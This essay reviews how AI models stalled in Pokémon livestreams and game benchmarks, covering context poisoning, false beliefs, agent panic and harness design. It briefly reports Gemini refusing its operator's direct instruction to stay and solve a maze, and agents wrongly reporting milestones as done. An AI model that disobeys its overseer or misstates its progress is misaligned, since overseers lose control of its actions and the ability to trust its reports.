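Opus 4.7 was quicker than Opus 4.5 to notice that an approach was failing and try another. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out how to use the Card Key on it. It left, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back. Opus 4.5 had spent more than 50,000 steps in the same building.

But Opus 4.7 also left places it could have finished. It had some difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, and left to get Flash, a move that helps human players by lighting up caves. Claude didn't need Flash because the harness already highlighted the tiles it could walk on. It was doing no worse in the tunnel than earlier Claudes had, and the viewer who described this thought it should have kept going.

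Opus 4.7 did the same thing across the game. It would enter a dungeon, run into trouble, travel to another, run into trouble there and go back to the first. In the step data, Claude more often entered a dungeon and completed other tasks before it got out than in earlier runs. A chart that lists the milestones in a fixed order doesn't show this, because players can complete many of them in any order. Claude eventually solved most of these puzzles, after walking a long way between them.

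This is roughly the reverse of the failure to change strategy. Changing methods within a puzzle usually helped Claude, but it lost time when it left a puzzle that could only be solved there. Yet one account found Opus 4.7 slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's launch page for Opus 4.7, Scott Wu, the head of the company behind the coding agent Devin, also praises the model for pushing through hard problems instead of giving up. Companies choose flattering quotations for such pages, but the model could still abandon puzzles in Pokémon and persist at coding. A failing program often produces an error message that helps the agent decide what to try next, whereas a wall in a cave provides very little information.

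One viewer had drawn the opposite lesson from Opus 4.5's run, that persistence is very effective. Viewers repeatedly declared the run doomed and asked the developer to step in, and each time Claude eventually found the answer by chance. A person who played that badly would have quit long before. The viewer was clearly at least partly right, since Opus 4.5 would not have reached Victory Road if it had stopped after 40,000 steps in Silph Co.

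But *Pokémon Red* is very forgiving for persistent players, since a blackout sets them back only a little. A player with even a small chance of blundering through each obstacle will tend to get through them all eventually. In a task where mistakes do lasting damage, or where time costs money, 112,000 steps of trial and error would count as a failure.

Persistence also explains only part of Opus 4.5's progress. It got into Erika's gym by leaving and returning with a different plan. In Silph Co. and the mansion, it stayed until it got lucky, and it would have finished sooner if it had reconsidered its assumption about items. Keeping the goal while changing the method helps, but Opus 4.5 was much better at keeping the goal than at changing the method.

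An agent in the middle of a puzzle can't easily tell whether to stay. Leaving makes sense if the missing item might be somewhere else or if the current plan has gone wrong, but neither was true in Rock Tunnel. The write-up of the Opus 4.7 run suggests that knowing when you are stuck may be harder than it looks, and includes a joke about the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program will ever finish, which no general method can solve.

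### Claude Fable 5 and the remake

A month after Opus 4.7's win, news came that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots. Anthropic said earlier Claude models had struggled with the remake even with more tools. *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* reports that Fable 5 took just over 50 hours, compared with about 30 for an average person. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had taken about an hour longer than Fable 5, with much more help from its harness.

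*FireRed* has the same story as *Red* and the same places where earlier models got stuck, so the total time limits how long any stall could have been. A 50-hour run could not have included weeks in Silph Co., or even the 69 hours that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent in Mt. Moon on its better attempt. Shorter stalls may have remained, but Anthropic published no full recording that would show them, only two short, edited videos, one of which soon disappeared. The same thread gave some reason to suspect, for the first time, that a Claude model had been trained on recordings of earlier runs, although there was too little information to be sure.

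In July 2026, Hu, a Pokémon fan, ran Fable 5 on a Chinese translation of *FireRed* using an independently built harness, as described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. At each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes. It had a tool for pressing buttons and got nothing else from the game. It won its first badge at turn 1,785 and was on its way to Mt. Moon when Hu stopped the run after 2,000 turns. It retested some walls that it should have remembered, but it recovered each time. The run supports Anthropic's account of the harness, but it ended before reaching any of the places where earlier Claudes had stalled.

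Hu instructed the model to treat its notes as guesses and to test any claim that the game had frozen by trying an action. This rule came from a stall in an earlier test, which shows the corrupted note in its simplest form. A small model running on Hu's own computer wrote in its notes that movement failed in every direction, then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run.

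Fable 5 also kept a false note that turned out to be harmless. In August it played *Pokémon Sapphire*, which is set in a different region from *FireRed*, and won the first badge at about turn 1,110. Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model's notes called the game *Ruby* from beginning to end. *Ruby* and *Sapphire* have different villains, and Fable 5 never checked which version it was playing. The mistake never affected its plans because it wrote "Team Aqua/Magma" to cover both possibilities.

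### Stalls that remained in mid-2026

Fable 5 did much worse in some other games. With the same harness, it started *Pokémon Crystal* three times and never got past Route 29, a road at the beginning of the game. It correctly identified that the player can jump down the ledges but not climb back up, looked for gaps along them and wrote down each failure. The session ended after 763 turns because Hu's credit had run out.

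By turn 278 of *FireRed*, Fable 5 had crossed its first road in both directions and run an errand between two towns. Hu thinks the difference came from how well the model remembered each game. In *FireRed*, it wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game mentioned it, despite instructions not to rely on its knowledge of Pokémon. It remembered *Crystal* less clearly, and knew which town came next but not how to get there.

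To remove this advantage, Hu gave Fable 5 a fan-made game from 2026 in which the player works for the villains, Team Rocket. The model is very unlikely to have seen a walkthrough for it. Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* compares this run with the one in *FireRed*, which also lasted 2,000 turns.

| | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, four trainers beaten | Middle of the first mission |
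| Time a person would need to get as far | About 2.5 to 3 hours | About 40 to 60 minutes |
| Times Claude wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screen images | 8% | 11% |

At turn 456, Fable 5 stood in front of a building it identified as a possible Pokémon Center, then walked on. More than 1,100 turns later, a character sent it to that building. The model wrote the errand down correctly but went back to the base where it had started. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing where the center might be. Its notes contained nothing false, but they didn't connect the errand with the building it had already seen.

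This run was slow, but Claude kept learning new things, so by that measure it was not one long stall. The screen images repeated almost as rarely as in *FireRed*. Claude lost a battle to another recruit, wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. It worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue, kept a list of dead ends and noted that a repeated conversation meant it should go another way. Opus 4.5 lacked these habits in Silph Co. In this run, Claude still walked in and out of the same rooms 17 times, and the text maps it tried to draw were too crude to guide it across an island.

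Hu guesses that Fable 5 could finish the first part of the game in 100,000 steps, but says this would show its patience more than its intelligence. The fan-made game also opens with a much harder maze than *FireRed* does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's knowledge. Hu plans to run *FireRed* again with its map rearranged, so that everything looks familiar but the routes the model remembers are wrong.

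## Gemini in Pokémon Blue and Crystal: the search for an item that does not exist

Fable 5's memory of *FireRed* helped it navigate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also remembered *FireRed*, but it was playing *Pokémon Blue*, and it spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in the remake.

Joel Zhang started streaming Gemini's first run on March 28, 2025. The model became champion on May 2, after 813 hours. A second run, which began on May 22, took half as long. Google describes both runs in *Gemini 2.5*.

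### What the software recorded and what Gemini wrote

Zhang's harness gave more help than Claude's. It read part of the game's memory and passed it to Gemini as text, along with a screenshot overlaid with some of the same information. It also kept a map that filled in as Gemini explored. The harness labelled each explored tile with its type (water, grass, spinner and so on) and how many times Gemini had visited it, and it marked the doors and stairs that led to other maps. Gemini had standing instructions to explore.

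Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the detailed record of Gemini's actions, and every 1,000 turns, the harness compressed the summaries again. Gemini also kept a list of goals, with three ranked and the rest covering things such as contingency plans and team composition. It had no notes file like Claude's, and Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), still listed one as a possible addition in June.

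A critic reviewed Gemini's last 100 actions every 25 turns. It also wrote a "walkthrough" that suggested what to do next. Zhang explains that the critic produced the walkthrough from Gemini's training data, without any published guide, and that it could often be wrong.

Gemini could use two specialised tools for some problems, a pathfinder and a boulder-puzzle strategist. Both were other instances of Gemini with their own instructions, and they worked out the moves by reasoning in text. Zhang added the boulder tool during the first run, after Gemini had solved two of Victory Road's four boulder puzzles by itself but was making slow progress on the other two.

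The software drew the map from the game's own data, so Gemini could not delete its directions through a cave the way Claude had in Mt. Moon. But Gemini wrote the goals, and only another copy of the same model checked them, so a mistaken goal could last.

### Tea for a thirsty guard

In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him fresh water, soda pop or lemonade from a vending machine. In *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the guard wants a special item called Tea instead. *Blue* has no Tea, but Gemini concluded several times that it needed some, and spent many hours trying to find it or give it to the guard.

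Gemini's memory of the Tea was accurate, but it came from *FireRed*. That game has the same story and towns as *Blue*, so most of what Gemini remembered from it would also have been true in *Blue*. Tea also fits the guard's remark that he is thirsty. Gemini could not have told from the memory alone that it came from the wrong version.

Not finding the Tea in one building was only weak evidence against the belief, because the Tea could still be in the next. The guard's refusals were also weak evidence, because in both versions he turns away a player who has no drink. The quickest way to test the belief was to buy a drink and take it to him.

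This was goal fixation caused by a false belief. The belief came from the model's weights, which may be why it kept coming back. Google doesn't record how each search ended, but Gemini must eventually have brought a guard a drink, because the game can't be finished otherwise.

The false belief that the guard needs Tea could then spread through the context. In a hypothetical case, Gemini meets the guard at turn 40, remembers the Tea and makes finding it a goal. At turn 50, the critic, which has the same context and training data, may well agree. At turn 100, a summary records that the guard needs Tea and that Gemini hasn't found it yet. The summary replaces the guard's actual words and the reasoning that would have shown that Gemini only remembered the Tea and never saw it mentioned in the game. By turn 1,000, ten summaries have been condensed into one. Gemini now bases its plans on the Tea,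 and when it finds a room empty, it concludes that the Tea must be somewhere else.

Google calls this context poisoning. The goals, the summary and the critic's advice agree because they all come from one mistaken memory, though their agreement looks like confirmation. Correcting only one of them might not help. If Gemini removed the Tea from its goals, for example, it could add the Tea back after reading the summary. This is probably part of why such errors took so long to undo.

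*Gemini 2.5* gives another example, in which Gemini planned to enter a house and leave again in the hope that a guard would move. Google calls such ideas obviously nonsensical to a human, which seems a little harsh. Characters in these games do leave their posts after certain events, as the policeman in Cerulean does once the player has met Bill, so a person might try the door once or twice. It is stranger that Gemini would repeat the same incorrect statement and act on it again. Google also attributes Gemini's deliberate blackouts, which resemble Claude's, to context poisoning.

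### Told to play like a beginner

For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game. He told it to disregard what it knew about the game's events and the locations of items and particular Pokémon. He wanted to prevent mistakes like the search for the Tea and to get a cleaner test of the model's reasoning.

Google thinks the instruction at least partly worked, because Gemini avoided several false beliefs from other games. But it may also have stopped Gemini from using correct knowledge, which Google says could have hurt Gemini in a few critical places.

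In a later run, Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, played *Pokémon Crystal* with a similar instruction. It didn't apply the solution to a puzzle with switches that open and close shutters, but when Zhang asked about the puzzle in a separate chat, it usually gave the right answer. Zhang concluded that the instruction could mask what a model had learned in training. A commenter quotes this passage in a Hacker News discussion started by alphabetting.

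Others in the discussion objected that a model can't forget on command, and that Gemini was only playing the part of someone who didn't know. This distinction matters little for explaining a stall, because Gemini didn't act on what it knew in either case.

A better reason to doubt Zhang's explanation comes from the second *Blue* run, where Gemini sometimes treated Full Heal as if it restored health. Full Heal only cures conditions such as poison, and Gemini described it correctly when people asked directly. The instruction to play like a beginner didn't cover what items do, so Gemini could fail to use its knowledge even when no instruction prevented it. The same might have happened with the shutters. To find out, someone would have to run that puzzle several times with the instruction and several times without it.

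A less drastic instruction could be based on Hu's rule for Fable 5, which was to treat notes as guesses. Gemini could have kept both the Tea and an ordinary drink as possible answers, then tried the one that was quicker to test first. But it would have had to think of the ordinary drink, since testing only the Tea would have sent it to search more buildings.

### Puzzles where the way forward leads away

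Gemini sometimes got stuck without a false belief, in puzzles that Google calls *topological traps*, where the target looks close and easy to reach but the correct solution requires a detour. On one floor of the Rocket Hideout, the correct staircase is to the south, but the player can reach it only by going the long way around. Route 13 is a maze with a single way through, a narrow pass at the top. On the third floor of Victory Road, the player has to push a boulder from the upper right to a switch in the upper left, and ignore the ladders, exits and other boulders to the south.

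Suppose an agent is standing against a wall, with a staircase two tiles south on the other side. The only gap in the wall is ten tiles east. If the agent always makes the move that brings it closest to the staircase, it will stay where it is, because every step towards the gap takes it further from the staircase, from two tiles away at the start to about ten at the gap.

A *breadth-first search* avoids this trap because it doesn't rank tiles by how close they look to the target. It lists every tile the agent can reach in one move, then every tile it can reach in two, and so on until the list includes the staircase.

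Gemini became so confused in the Rocket Hideout maze that Zhang told it directly to stay on the floor and solve the maze. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post comparing the two streams, Gemini refused and left the floor. On April 14, Zhang gave Gemini the pathfinder, which could simulate a route search in text, and Gemini then solved the maze.

The same model could therefore solve the whole maze in one attempt as the pathfinder, provided its context wasn't too long, but couldn't solve it while walking through it as the player. This may be because the pathfinder settled on a complete route before the character moved, whereas the player had to decide at each step to keep walking away from its target. The pathfinder also had instructions written for this one job, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

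Claude Opus 4.5 had similar trouble with the two arrows in the same building, so the weakness is not limited to Google's models. Having a pathfinder doesn't guarantee a solution, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, often failed to find simpler paths with the same harness.

The map could also make things worse. When the stream continued after Gemini's first win, Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon. It had already explored the cave, so its map had no blank areas left to lead it towards the exit. A viewer thought the lack of blank areas was holding it back.

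### Panic and long contexts

When its Pokémon were low on health or running out of uses for their moves, Gemini wrote repeatedly that it had to heal them or escape at once. Its reasoning seemed to get worse at the same time, and for whole stretches it stopped using the pathfinder. Google calls this *agent panic*. It happened often enough that viewers noticed it as it happened.

"Panic" describes Gemini's text and is not evidence that it felt anything. The repeated warnings also may or may not have caused the bad play. A long struggle in a cave wears down the team and fills up the context, so being stuck might cause both the warnings and the bad play. One test would be to load a saved game and show Gemini a false, low figure for its team's health. If it stopped using the pathfinder, the low figure alone would be enough to cause the problem.

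If panic does make Gemini play worse, it could prolong a stall, because crossing a cave again after an escape means more battles and another chance to run low on health.

Google reports anecdotally that Gemini tends to repeat itself in long contexts, but this is also hard to interpret because Google gives no counts. Gemini's pathfinder often worked with more than 100,000 tokens and still found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. Google distinguishes between finding information in a long context and using it to form a new plan.

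A long, repetitive history could also be the result of getting stuck rather than the cause, because any agent that has been stuck for a long time will have one, whatever got it stuck. Telling the two explanations apart requires a controlled experiment that gives agents equally long histories, some repetitive and some varied.

### Playing without the pictures

Gemini played roughly as well when Zhang removed the images for part of the game, although poor vision was one suspected cause of Claude's stalls. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on Google's report, takes this to mean that the text and tools were enough to play the game.

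That is a fair reading for this harness. Misreading images can't have been Gemini's main difficulty in that part of the game. It probably doesn't explain the Tea mistake either, because Gemini was wrong about what the guard wanted and knew it didn't have the item.

But the test is weak evidence about how a model with better vision would have done, because the harness already gave Gemini most of what it needed as text, so the images could add little. Zhang's test doesn't contradict the view in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that both models would do much better if they could fully understand what they were shown.

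It also doesn't show that the remaining stalls came from bad planning, since Gemini may have misunderstood the text map. Google doesn't identify the part of the game or give any measurements, and "roughly as well" could be true overall even if there was a difference that mattered in certain puzzles. A more informative test would compare several attempts at the same puzzle with images only, text only and both.

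### Why the second run was faster

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| Harness | Changed during the run | Fixed |
| Knowledge of the game | Free to use it | Told to disregard most of it |
| Time to finish | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |
| Actions | About 106,500 | About 36,800 |
| Attempts to get both moves in the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
| Seafoam Islands, an optional cave | Avoided | Crossed |

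The second run took half as long as the first, but the improvement was somewhat larger than that. The run needed only about a third as many actions, which averaged about 40 seconds each instead of 27. It also included the Seafoam Islands, a five-floor cave that Google considers probably the hardest in the game.

We can't say how much of the difference between the two runs came from the model, because the harness and the instructions changed too. In the first run, Gemini reached the Rocket Hideout before it had a pathfinder, whereas it had the finished tools from the start of the second. Google compared different models in the same harness and found that the choice of model had a strong effect, but we can't determine from those runs how the two versions of 2.5 Pro differed.

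Luck also affected Gemini's progress. In the first run, it failed one attempt at the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. Each visit costs money and is limited to 500 steps, so a small mistake like this can waste a whole attempt. The post comparing Gemini with Claude estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year.

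Zhang also intervened in the first run. On *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, he says he adjusted the harness to improve Gemini's general decisions and gave only one specific hint, that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. The order to stay in the Rocket Hideout and solve the maze seems fairly specific too, although Gemini didn't follow it. For the second run, Zhang said he would step in only if a limitation of the system had trapped Gemini. He was prepared to wait weeks before deciding this had happened, and would then restart the run.

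Gemini still wasted time in that run. It needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the champion, partly because its team was weaker than in the first run. After some defeats, it failed to change strategy and spent hours solving Victory Road again. It could have flown straight back to the Elite Four, because it had the right move and had already unlocked the destination.

### The Crystal race

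Later in 2025, Zhang ran Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro side by side on *Pokémon Crystal*, a longer game with two regions and 16 badges, and described the race that December in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Gemini 3 Pro won every badge and defeated Red, a hidden opponent at the end of the game, without losing a battle. By then Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's summary of the results, *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*.

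Gemini 2.5 Pro got caught in a loop in the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower the player has to climb. 80aj's *AI Agent Showdown* (2025), another short summary, mentions the loop but doesn't say how long it lasted or what Gemini believed. One person in the Hacker News discussion, who had recently played the game, was surprised because they had found the lighthouse fairly obvious. They had solved the Goldenrod Underground puzzle only by trial and error and still didn't understand how they had done it.

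Published reports agree that Gemini 3 Pro was more efficient than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they differ on how much. Aigazine reports that Gemini 3 Pro beat Red after about 24,178 turns and that 2.5 Pro also finished, after 42,108. That can't be right if the older model had only four badges. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Gemini 3 Pro took 17 days and 1.88 billion tokens, and projects that 2.5 Pro would have needed 69 days and more than 15 billion. 80aj reports that the newer model used only 60% fewer tokens. Some of these figures may compare the models at a point both had reached, while others estimate how long the slower one would have taken to finish.

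The number of days is also a poor measure of speed, because Gemini 3 Pro was often unavailable when Google's servers were overloaded. Gemini 2.5 Pro had this problem much less often, so the newer model's lead in actual playing time was probably larger than the difference in days. But people in the discussion pointed out that each model had only one run. Some also suspected that Google had trained Gemini 3 Pro on accounts of where its predecessor got stuck. Nobody offered direct evidence, but one commenter suggested a good test, editing the game so that a puzzle had a different solution.

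Gemini 3 Pro also stalled at times. In the eighth gym, the player pushes boulders through holes in the floor. The data from the game's memory didn't show which boulders had fallen, and Gemini was stuck in a loop for a long time. It got out by looking at the screenshots, which had seemed dispensable in *Blue* but here were the only place it could see the fallen boulders.

Gemini 3 Pro also assumed that the left and right buttons would tune the in-game radio. It lost hours before finding that the correct buttons were up and down, although this was very simple to test. It often failed to check such assumptions, and it overlooked what characters in the game said about puzzles. It tended to do one task at a time. Sometimes it recognized that it should change the order of its team but put this off until a battle had begun.

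Gemini could be resourceful with other obstacles. The harness didn't allow long button sequences for renaming Pokémon, so Gemini wrote its own tool to enter them. Zhang had chosen Gemini's tools in *Blue*, so the *Crystal* win depended less on ready-made help in this respect. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished *Crystal* in 108 hours with a fairly minimal harness, compared with about 424 hours for Gemini 3 Pro. The harnesses differed too much for a fair comparison of the models, but both models finished a longer game than *Blue* without the particular set of tools Zhang had built for *Blue*.

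## Game benchmarks that separate vision, prior knowledge and tooling from planning

When Claude or Gemini stalled in Pokémon, it might have misread the screen, remembered the wrong game, lacked a tool or planned badly, and often it did several of these at once. A benchmark can remove one of these causes. If a model receives no images and still walks in circles, misreading the screen can't be the whole explanation. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 remove causes in different ways.

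### Text adventures, with nothing to see

When Zhang removed the images from part of Gemini's game, Gemini still had a text map and a pathfinder. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) removes the tools as well. It uses 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s game company. The player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "go north" and reads what happens. A game can take a person more than 30 hours and needs hundreds of exact commands.

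Each turn, the model receives the complete, unsummarised history of the game, including its own earlier reasoning, and replies with brief reasoning and one command. The game saves automatically after each turn, and letting the model return to any earlier point noticeably improved play. Runs stop after 500 turns because longer ones added little. Each model played once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets, whose clues are often cryptic. The score is the average share of a game's essential checkpoints that the model reached.

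| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |

The hints nearly doubled GPT-5's score, so a large part of its difficulty was working out what the puzzles required. But even with the hints, most models failed to finish most of the games.

Some of the failures seem to resemble those in Pokémon. As the history grew, sometimes past 100,000 tokens, models treated items as picked up when they weren't, or walked in loops. They also became more likely to repeat old actions than to make new plans, as Google had noticed with Gemini. In *Zork I*, models misidentified where they had dropped a matchbook, giving the Studio instead of the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse their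 directions. Phan and colleagues don't report how often each failure happened.

In the matchbook mistake, the models wrongly recalled a correct record that was still in their context window. The game has no pictures and the models kept no notes, so the mistake can't have come from a misread screenshot or a corrupted note. This makes the deletion of Claude's notes in Mt. Moon seem a little less decisive, because Claude could still have misremembered the notes if it had kept them.

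TextQuests doesn't remove prior knowledge, since people have published solutions to these games for decades. The low scores without hints suggest that the models couldn't recall much of what they needed, but half-remembered solutions might also have misled them, as the Tea misled Gemini.

### New games without instructions

Ruling out a memorised walkthrough requires a new game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 puzzle games made by the foundation's studio, 110 of which are private.

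The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had finished on their first encounter.

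The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above the human score. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count more. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used about five times as many actions as a person, when the level is worth only about 4%.

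This scoring gives almost no credit for continuing despite repeated mistakes, which is how Opus 4.5 got through Silph Co. A model that scores near zero might therefore still have finished eventually.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Poor vision doesn't seem to have been the main reason for these low scores. In a variant of one game, a harness hand-built by researchers raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, so the model could read that grid well enough to play. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the same harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses didn't carry over to games their designers hadn't seen.

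### How the models failed in spring 2026

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the benchmark and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

Most often, a model identified what a control did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint. The model never inferred that it should turn the container the right way and then dip it to copy the target picture.

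Models also mistook the new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a puzzle about key combinations as *Breakout*, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. In Push to Talk's interview *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation said a model would decide it was playing something like *Pac-Man* and be unable to drop the idea. A model can't have memorised a walkthrough for a new game, but it can still bring in false ideas from other games. The Tea problem was similar, except that Gemini's memory came from a version of the game it was playing.

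The clearest example of a persistent false belief comes from Opus 4.7, which finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter, and winning made the wrong theory look confirmed. The next level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 now believed it had to click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

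The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it confidently, whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to use it. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect, then went on to consider *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi. An instruction to question its theory might have helped Opus 4.7 but would probably have made GPT-5.5 worse. GPT-5.5's reasoning was recorded in a special test mode because the model didn't return it in the normal one.

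### From under 1% to 100%

These reported failures were out of date within months. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. An adapted setup, the *provider adapter*, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations.

| Model | When reported (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
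| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on November 18. The later figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

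Part of the rise came from memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compact its context. One of the games was the paint puzzle that Opus 4.7 had failed. No leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than its first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings.

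Some of the stubbornness seen in the spring may therefore have come from the harness. If a model wrote down its theory but lost the reasoning behind it, any doubts that reasoning contained would have been lost too. Nobody has rerun Opus 4.7 with its reasoning preserved, so we can't say how much this would have helped.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasises the gap between Astra's scores with and without the adapter, but the headline goes too far. ARC Prize says the adapter preserves the model's own work and doesn't supply a strategy for the games. Astra also scored 62.7% without it, compared with 0.5% for the best model in March, so the model must have improved a great deal too, unless the standard setup had changed in some important way.

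Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort support the idea that memory mattered. In the standard setup, it scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98% and 100% at every level from medium up. Without its earlier reasoning, Astra probably had to work out much of the game again at each turn, which would explain why more reasoning effort raised its score so much in the standard setup.

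At least one language model can now play an unfamiliar game without getting stuck on a wrong theory. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it must have either formed the right theory early or dropped wrong ones quickly.

The score doesn't show whether Astra is good at revising wrong theories or rarely starts with one. In the second case, it might still be bad at revising them. Someone could test this by giving Astra a false note at the start of a level, such as "clicking fills the target", and counting the actions it takes before it abandons the idea.

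We also don't know how far the ability extends. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games, recording things like the positions and lengths of moving parts, but called the robustness of this ability the key question. The foundation had also warned that a developer could raise its score by training a model on many similar games. A person can finish one of these games in about 20 minutes, so a high score is only weak evidence about beliefs that could last for weeks.

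*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system built on an open model. The agent tests ideas with short runs of actions and saves the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. Opus 4.5 needed a list of rejected ideas like this in Silph Co., although it would have had to identify which idea to reject. Frieder's agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which isn't directly comparable with the scores above. Frieder credits this result to many design and training choices together, so we don't know how much the saved files contributed.

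### The same harness for every model

On the Pokémon streams, each model usually had its own harness. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares agents by breaking each one into five parts: how it receives the game state, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets and any extra training. Researchers can then change either the model or the harness while holding the other fixed.

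The task covers the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym leader, and is divided into 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the model thinks. The organisers' harness has a pathfinder, a way to look up knowledge, and sub-agents for battles, gym puzzles, self-reflection and checking whether the agent has met an objective. It also compacts the context automatically.

With this harness, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5.2 fell between the Claude and Gemini models. The average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. The choice of model matters, but time is a poor measure of planning because a model can also lose time by thinking slowly. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, took longer than Flash but needed fewer actions. Sonnet's times also varied by more than 14 hours between runs, which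 is another reason not to conclude much from a single playthrough.

Changing the harness had an even larger effect. Without one, leading models completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in conversations with characters. Karten and colleagues also tried the programming harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Models using these were impressive at first, but often made false assumptions about how far they had got in the game.

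Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same kind of mistake when it listed Mt. Moon as cleared. The organisers' harness may have prevented such mistakes by checking objectives separately. But it also differed from the programming harnesses in its tools and memory, so the comparison can't show how much the check helped. The harness also does some of the planning. When a model finishes the route with a pathfinder and a puzzle sub-agent, the result shows that the combination works, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model could have planned the route alone.

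The paper also describes how each family of models tends to fail:

- Claude models followed false information for long periods once it had entered their context.
- Gemini models switched back and forth between contradictory goals.
- GPT models kept to poor plans for hours or days.
- Qwen models got caught in endless calculations during battles, rechecking simple facts such as how water fares against fire.

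The first three fit the persistent false belief, a goal problem and the failure to change strategy, but Karten and colleagues give no counts. The differences between models may not be stable either. In the ARC-AGI-3 replays, it was Claude that committed too firmly, while GPT-5.5 couldn't commit at all. Gemini's long search for Tea also doesn't fit a pattern of switching goals too often. How a model fails probably depends at least as much on its version and the task as on the company that made it.

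### Experiments with hidden rules

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes both images and the chance to rely on a memorised solution. An agent must discover invented rules by experiment, and can write notes and run Python code.

In the first environment, the agent moves around a grid of letters, each with a hidden effect. Landing on C, for example, earns a point on the first, third and fifth visits but nothing on the second or fourth. The second applies five hidden transformations to pairs of letter sequences. In the third, a genetics laboratory, the agent breeds alien organisms, which have three copies of each gene, to find out how they inherit traits.

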